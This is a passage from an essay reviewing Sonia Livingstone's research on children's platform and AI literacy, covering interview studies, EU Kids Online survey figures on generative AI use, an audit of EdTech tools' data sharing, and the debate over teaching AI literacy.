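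Cookie notices are a poor form of disclosure, so their failure does not show that all disclosure fails. A short note beside a video explaining why it appeared might work better. The example does show that regulators should test whether users understand a disclosure, as well as whether a company has made one. It does not refute Livingstone's argument, because she treats transparency as necessary for literacy but does not say it is enough.

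Understanding also does not give people control. Revealing Reality's *Children's data lives, in their own words* found that agreeing to data collection is often the only way children can use a service, and that they consider social media crucial to their social lives. A perfectly clear notice would inform these children better but leave them with the same choice. This is why Stoilova and colleagues asked for an environment that offers "real choices" as well as being legible. The argument for legibility does not by itself justify the demand for real choices.

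### When young people understand the platform and still come to harm

The first objection would be strongest if people who had worked out a platform's rules could use them to stay safe. Livingstone and six colleagues, among them clinical psychologists and a psychiatrist, studied whether digital literacy helped young people with mental health difficulties to cope with problems online. Their paper, *Can platform literacy protect vulnerable young people against the risky affordances* (Livingstone, Jessen and colleagues, 2026), appeared online in 2025 and in the 2026 volume of *Information, Communication & Society*.

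The same seven researchers described their fieldwork in an earlier project report, *Young people experiencing internet-related mental health difficulties* (Livingstone, Stoilova and colleagues, 2022). They interviewed 62 people aged 12 to 22, 30 in Norway and 32 in the UK. The group included 46 girls and 16 boys, and most were aged 16 to 19. All the Norwegian participants had a diagnosed mental illness, while the British participants had a wider range of difficulties, a few of them mild or hard to establish. The researchers recruited them through clinics and youth organisations between November 2021 and April 2022, before generative AI was in wide use. Interviews lasted 45 to 105 minutes and covered experiences such as self-harm content, eating disorders, bullying and sexual abuse online.

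Many participants knew a good deal about ranking and personalisation. They compared platforms by what appeared on the screen, how the businesses operated and what support users could get. They seemed to have learned much of this by talking to friends, experimenting together and relating their online experiences to their own histories. Livingstone and colleagues identified two reasons these young people saw extreme content. Platforms promote whatever is trending, so upsetting posts can reach people who never looked for them. Personalisation then shows each person more of what affects them most. In *Adolescents experiencing internet-related mental health difficulties*, a preliminary version of the project report, a 14-year-old British girl with disordered eating recalled that her feed had filled with "what I eat in a day" videos, in which people ate tiny amounts. She thought the algorithm had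 changed.

In *Platform Power and Experiences from the Margin*, a conference paper on the same interviews, Stoilova, Livingstone and colleagues (2022) reported that participants moved between platforms, controlled who could see their posts and knew how to "game the algorithm" to make their feeds more positive. They also tried to anticipate what might upset them. Using this knowledge was a burden even when it worked, and in the 2026 article the researchers described the constant effort as hypervigilance.

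A feed reflects what someone has looked at before, so it may keep showing them material they now find unbearable. Participants described spirals of increasingly extreme content that they struggled to leave, and knowing why this happened did not give them a reliable way to stop it.

Other failures had less to do with algorithms. Some participants could not use their skills when they were ill, and some took risks they knew to be unwise. Leaving a harmful online community could feel like betraying its members. Some had learned to hide their experiences from parents and therapists, which made it harder for anyone to help. Livingstone and colleagues concluded that advanced skills do not necessarily lead to better mental health and can lead to riskier use. This agrees with the mixed results of Livingstone's 2021 skills review, and the interviews also describe how this happens.

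When their efforts failed, participants tended to blame themselves. Livingstone had warned of this when she objected to responsibilising, although these young people assumed that coping was their job without having to be told. They still expected society to provide better digital literacy education, as well as clinical support, regulation and better design.

Interviews like these can show how someone can understand a platform and still be harmed by it, and which steps led from one video to a relapse, as she remembers them. They refute the claim that understanding a platform always protects people. But without a comparison group, they cannot show whether platform literacy reduced the harm, since the same participants might have fared much worse without it. They also cannot show how common these experiences are, because the Norwegian team asked clinics for young people who had already had challenging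 experiences online. For good ethical reasons, both teams also favoured people who were in treatment or recovery or had mild symptoms, so the interviews may miss those whom platforms harm most.

Other research has not yet filled the gap. In *Digital literacy and online resilience as facilitators of young people's well-being?*, Vissenberg, d'Haenens and Livingstone (2022) found few studies on whether digital literacy protects young people, and concluded that more research was needed. Livingstone has since worked on a larger project, whose 2024 protocol LSE lists among her publications. It follows a community sample of British adolescents for twelve months to test how their online activity and their reactions to it relate to symptoms of depression. Because the researchers only observe the teenagers, they will have difficulty proving causes, but they can see whether the symptoms came before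 or after the online activity and the reactions to it.

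## AI literacy and children's use of generative AI

A social media feed selects and ranks messages that other people have made, whereas a generative AI system such as ChatGPT composes a new message in answer to whatever the user types. It predicts what should come next from patterns in a vast amount of earlier text, so an answer can read well and still be wrong. Livingstone directs LSE's Digital Futures for Children centre, where she studies how children use these systems. The centre works with the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation.

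### What AI literacy means

In *AI literacy in an unequal world*, Stoilova and Livingstone (2025) asked whether educating children about AI can deliver the safe and meaningful use that policymakers, teachers and parents hope for. They described children as fast adopters who often do not understand well enough how the systems work, cannot ensure they benefit from them, and do not grasp the implications of using them. **AI literacy**, which would fill these gaps, means understanding what AI systems do, where they fail and whose interests they serve, well enough to use or refuse them sensibly.

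Researchers in the EU Kids Online network divide the knowledge needed for AI literacy into functional and critical. A pupil who can write a good prompt and knows that the answer may contain invented facts has functional knowledge. She needs critical knowledge to ask why a company offers the chatbot free, how much energy it uses, or what harm it does to jobs and copyright holders.

Stoilova and Livingstone added that the challenges facing AI literacy programmes would be familiar to media literacy practitioners. Their fieldwork supports this, since they found that children mostly taught themselves, few had help from adults, money and language affected what they could use, and they knew little about what companies did with their data.

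### What children in four countries noticed

That fieldwork was the RIGHTS.AI project, in which researchers interviewed 15 users of generative AI aged 13 to 17 in each of Brazil, India, Kenya and Thailand in early 2025. *Children's rights in the age of generative AI* (Stoilova, Livingstone and Atabey, 2025) combines the findings from the four countries.

The children used AI for homework, language learning, writing, entertainment and sometimes emotional support, according to LSE's *Children and young people across the world call for safer, fairer AI* (2025). UNICEF's *Skills for an AI world* describes how some in Brazil and Thailand also made art and music with it. Many had received inaccurate answers, and the children were often aware of linguistic, cultural and racial bias. The researchers concluded that generative AI frequently failed to recognise or respect the children's circumstances.

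The children understood much less about how companies collected their data. Most used free versions of generative AI tools, which LSE says exposed them to weaker safeguards and extensive data harvesting. Manisha, a 16-year-old in India, thought people already placed "an inordinate amount of trust in all of these companies", and gave Google Photos as an example.

A child who knows the subject or the culture can recognise a wrong answer or a clumsy stereotype on the screen, but data collection isn't visible there. The children therefore became better at criticising what the chatbot wrote than what the company recorded, much as the British children in the 2020 focus groups knew more about their posts than about how they were profiled.

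According to UNICEF's *How AI can transform Africa's learning crisis into a development opportunity*, participants in Kenya had mainly taught themselves AI literacy, and one asked for "a Kid AI class where we learn safely". But the children did not think education alone was enough. Jamai, 17, also from Kenya, described a triangle of responsibility between parents, government and developers. The project had only 60 interviewees, all of them already users, so it cannot show how common these views are.

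### Use, trust and understanding in Europe

*European children's use and understanding of generative AI* (2026), by the EU Kids Online network, draws on a survey of 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries, carried out between April and November 2025. The network also interviewed 244 people aged 13 to 17 in 15 countries, all of whom had used generative AI at least occasionally. Livingstone is not an author, but she helped design the survey and interviews and led the UK interviews.

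In the survey, 72% had used generative AI in the past month. The figure rose from 45% of children aged 9 and 10 to 86% of those aged 15 and 16, and was only 40% in Ireland but 94% in Austria. The Czech figure was 100% in every age group, which is hard to believe and may have raised the average slightly. Schoolwork was the most common purpose:

- 35% had used AI to summarise or explain a longer text;
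- 33% had used it to write essays or stories for school;
- 25% had asked for recommendations, such as what to watch or buy;
- 15% had talked to it about their worries, and 15% about health or fitness.

The survey measured trust only indirectly. Across six countries, 12% of users said they used AI because they trusted it more than other sources, ranging from 2% in Croatia to 23% in Switzerland. Many more may trust it but use it for other reasons. In the interviews, most children considered generative AI generally reliable, and a 17-year-old Austrian girl said, "ChatGPT always provides correct answers."

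Others had learned to check AI's answers. Francesco, a 17-year-old Italian, tested a chatbot by asking why the front brake is on the right, although he knew it was on the left. The chatbot gave him a convincing explanation for the false claim. Sam, a 14-year-old in the UK, began to double-check answers after getting a wrong one in maths, and thought he would otherwise have kept trusting them.

Sam learned caution from an error he could see. The interviews ended in July 2025, and today's leading models rarely get school maths wrong. This creates a problem for teachers because, although pupils will need to catch fewer mistakes, they will also have fewer chances to discover that a confident answer can be false.

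The interviewees admitted knowing little about how the systems work, and many thought of AI as a better version of Google. Some confided in a chatbot because it would not judge them or gossip. One Italian girl said, "it can't throw it back in your face". However, the company that runs the chatbot may keep what she typed. Children in the earlier focus groups had also applied the rules of friendship to businesses.

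Children reported that AI tools made more errors in languages such as Estonian and Latvian, so some switched to English. A Basque girl doubted that many tools catered for her language at all. Children who know little English cannot solve this problem by learning to write better prompts.

Livingstone co-authored the network's full comparative study, which EU Kids Online (2026) published in September. It covered 28,465 children aged 10 to 16 in 19 countries and found that around two-thirds regularly used AI tools. The earlier figure of 72% comes from the same round of surveys but is based on different ages, countries and measures, so the difference does not show that use fell.

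Children rated their technical and communication skills as relatively strong, but they were weaker at evaluating information, understanding how algorithms shape what they see, and creating content. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Hate speech, loss of control over AI and privacy* reports that only 30% trusted companies to protect their privacy, while 39% did not believe companies adequately protected data on their online behaviour. Many children therefore distrust companies without knowing much about what those companies do, which resembles the vague suspicion that Carrigan feared.

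In Italy, 50% of boys and 38% of girls said they could check whether online information was true, though the boys may simply have been more confident.

The UK did not take part in either survey. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published on 24 November, also reports that two-thirds of adults use them. Both groups were turning to chatbots for companionship. The social media ban for under-16s will not settle how to respond to this, since both its supporters and its critics expect children to keep using AI tools.

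### The four components and a homework answer

The four-part definition of media literacy predates ChatGPT by some thirty years, so it is worth testing whether it applies to a chatbot. The following example is invented and is not Livingstone's.

Suppose a 14-year-old has to explain why the Irish famine of the 1840s killed so many people. She asks a free chatbot, which replies with three clear paragraphs on the potato blight, poor families' dependence on one crop and the British government's relief policy. The reply includes a quotation from Charles Trevelyan, the Treasury official who oversaw relief.

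The **access** part of media literacy still mostly applies to generative AI. A child needs a device and a connection, and the free version may stop answering after a few questions, as one British 13-year-old complained to EU Kids Online. But AI now also reaches children who did not ask for it, so literacy has to include knowing how to avoid a tool as well as how to get one. Interviewees were surprised when a chatbot appeared in Snapchat and AI summaries appeared above their Google results.

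**Analysis** is harder. She can still study the language, such as whether the answer says that people died or that the government let them die. But if she asks who is speaking, as Buckingham taught students to do, she will not find a single author, because the wording depends on the training data, the company's adjustments and her own question. Rewording the question and comparing the answers would be a good exercise, but it would not tell her why they differed. Her classmates will also have different answers, so the class has no common text to discuss unless the teacher chooses one.

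She can still **evaluate** the quotation by searching for it and checking whether a historian or an archive gives the same words. If the chatbot links to its sources, she has some of the help that a book's opening pages provide, but she has to open the links to see whether they support the answer. The explanation is harder to judge because historians disagree about how much blame the government deserves, and a smooth paragraph can hide that disagreement. She also asked because she did not know the subject, which makes it hard for her to notice what is missing.

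Creation is the part of Livingstone's definition of media literacy that is hardest to apply to generative AI. Her pedagogic argument for including it was that people understand media best by making some, which assumes that they do the making themselves. A pupil who pastes a chatbot's answer into her homework has produced an essay without practising how to write one. Markus, a 15-year-old Norwegian, told EU Kids Online that a teacher had praised him for using his own words when he had barely changed the AI's. If the pupil writes a draft first and asks the chatbot for objections, she may learn a good deal. The phrase "create messages" covers both uses, so a teacher has to look at how she worked as well as what she handed in.

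### The classroom audit

Careful checking protects the girl from some wrong answers, but it does much less to protect her data when the school has chosen the tool.

In *A child rights audit of GenAI in EdTech*, Atabey, Sylwander and Livingstone (2025) examined five tools used in education: Character.AI, Grammarly, MagicSchool AI, Microsoft Copilot and Mind's Eye. They worked through each product as a user would, analysed its policies and consulted children, educators and experts. They then compared their findings with children's rights under the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child.

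Some of the tools helped children take part and express themselves. But when she announced the findings, Livingstone (2025) wrote that all five shared children's data in ways that did not comply with the GDPR, the main data protection law. MagicSchool AI, marketed as "best for safety", exposed children as young as 12 to tracking by erotic and friend-finder websites. Grammarly let companies such as Facebook and Google track pupils' activity, and wrongly flagged students' work as plagiarism. Some British children who disclosed mental health struggles received American helpline numbers they could not call.

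Teaching could help with the helplines, because a pupil can learn where to find a British number, although someone in distress may not stop to check. It would help less with tracking. If her teacher sets a task in one of these tools, the girl may know exactly what a tracker is and still be unable to see which companies receive her data. She might block some trackers on her own laptop, but probably not on a school computer, and blocking them does not stop a company from passing on data it already holds. If she refuses to use the tool, she misses the work.

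This is the clearest case in Livingstone's research of a risk that pupils cannot avoid, however well they are taught. Education could still help, since a well-informed head teacher could choose another product. The Scottish Government has used the audit as one of four pieces of evidence in its children's rights assessment of guidance on AI in schools, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Better EdTech Futures*.

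The audit covered only five tools, which cannot represent the whole market, and companies may have changed them since 2025. Its finding on the GDPR is the researchers' judgement, not a regulator's ruling. If the researchers are right, the companies were breaking existing law. The UK also has a statutory code of 15 design standards for online services that children are likely to use, and the researchers later tested the same tools against it, as MediaLaws' *(Un)fairness by design* explains. Enforcing these rules might therefore achieve more than writing new ones.

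### What Livingstone says is not yet known

Livingstone is one of 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, chosen from more than 2,600 applicants. The panel has seven working groups, and hers covers human rights, information and democracy. She wants it to consult children around the world. It planned to prepare an initial report for a summit in Geneva in July 2026.

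In *Protecting children in the age of AI*, an article from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, Livingstone said it is too early to know AI's full effect on children, including on their sleep, or whether AI tools help them more than other resources do. She said it is also unknown whether talking to AI companions changes children's idea of what a human is, or damages their mental health in ways that will appear in 10 or 20 years. She accepted that AI-assisted learning can help children with disabilities and special needs, but wanted more research. She said of AI tools in general, "It's promising, but I'm not going to say it's beneficial as of yet."

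Livingstone was less hesitant about harm that is already visible, such as AI-made sexual abuse images and apps that make a person in a photograph appear naked. She also objected that companies were "hoovering up" children's data for large language models without consent or regard for the fact that it came from children. AI literacy offers little protection against this, because a child's words or pictures may have entered a training set before the child could read or had used a chatbot.

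Livingstone said she had not seen a decline in young people's critical thinking, "let alone a decline attributable to uses of AI". Many of the EU Kids Online interviewees, however, feared that AI was making them lazy, and a 13-year-old Italian boy complained that ChatGPT "doesn't help you", but "does it for you". Neither her impression nor their fears can establish whether critical thinking has declined. That would take studies that test the same pupils over several years.

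### Should teaching wait for better evidence?

Supporters of AI literacy have a strong reply to this caution, because children are already using AI. *A New Direction for Students in an AI World* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, argues that it is "not too late to bend the arc" of AI towards better learning. Brookings consulted more than 500 people across 50 countries, reviewed over 400 studies and concluded that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently overshadow its benefits. The study was a "premortem", an exercise in imagining what could go wrong, so it was likely to find many risks. Its recommendations include AI literacy for pupils, teachers, parents and education leaders.

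JRF's *We must act on AI literacy to protect public power* makes a similar case for the wider public. It argues that researchers already have ways to classify and measure AI literacy, and now need to combine them with practical local and national action.

Whatever the answers to Livingstone's questions, pupils can already learn to check quotations, keep private details out of chatbots and write a draft before asking for help. Without lessons, they will probably learn about AI from classmates and TikTok, as many of the European interviewees did. Some parents could help, but others knew less about AI than their children. Elena, a 15-year-old Italian, said that with proper teaching she would use AI "in a much more rational way", because she did not know when it was reliable.

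Livingstone does not oppose any of this, but she has doubts about claims that AI benefits children. In a comment on EU Kids Online's *European children's use and understanding of Generative AI* (2026), she called for "urgent, evidence-based action" to stop AI from deepening inequality. She also considers creating toolkits for parents a priority, and advises parents to talk with their children. Only half the children in the September study said their parents talked to them about what they did online, down from 66% in 2020.

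But it is hard to be both "urgent" and "evidence-based". Surveys and interviews can show that children need AI literacy, but not which lessons work. The trials of media literacy teaching mostly predate chatbots, and their results were mixed. Technology companies are also entering school systems through partnerships with governments, so a course on AI could become training in one company's product. EU Kids Online wants schools to decide what pupils should learn before such products arrive on a large scale.

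Schools could begin with the simple lessons and test them as they go. A good test would give pupils both correct and incorrect chatbot answers some months after the course, to check for the general scepticism seen in the Ukrainian experiment. A pupil who learns to reject everything a chatbot tells her will avoid its mistakes but lose the explanations that many of the interviewees found useful.
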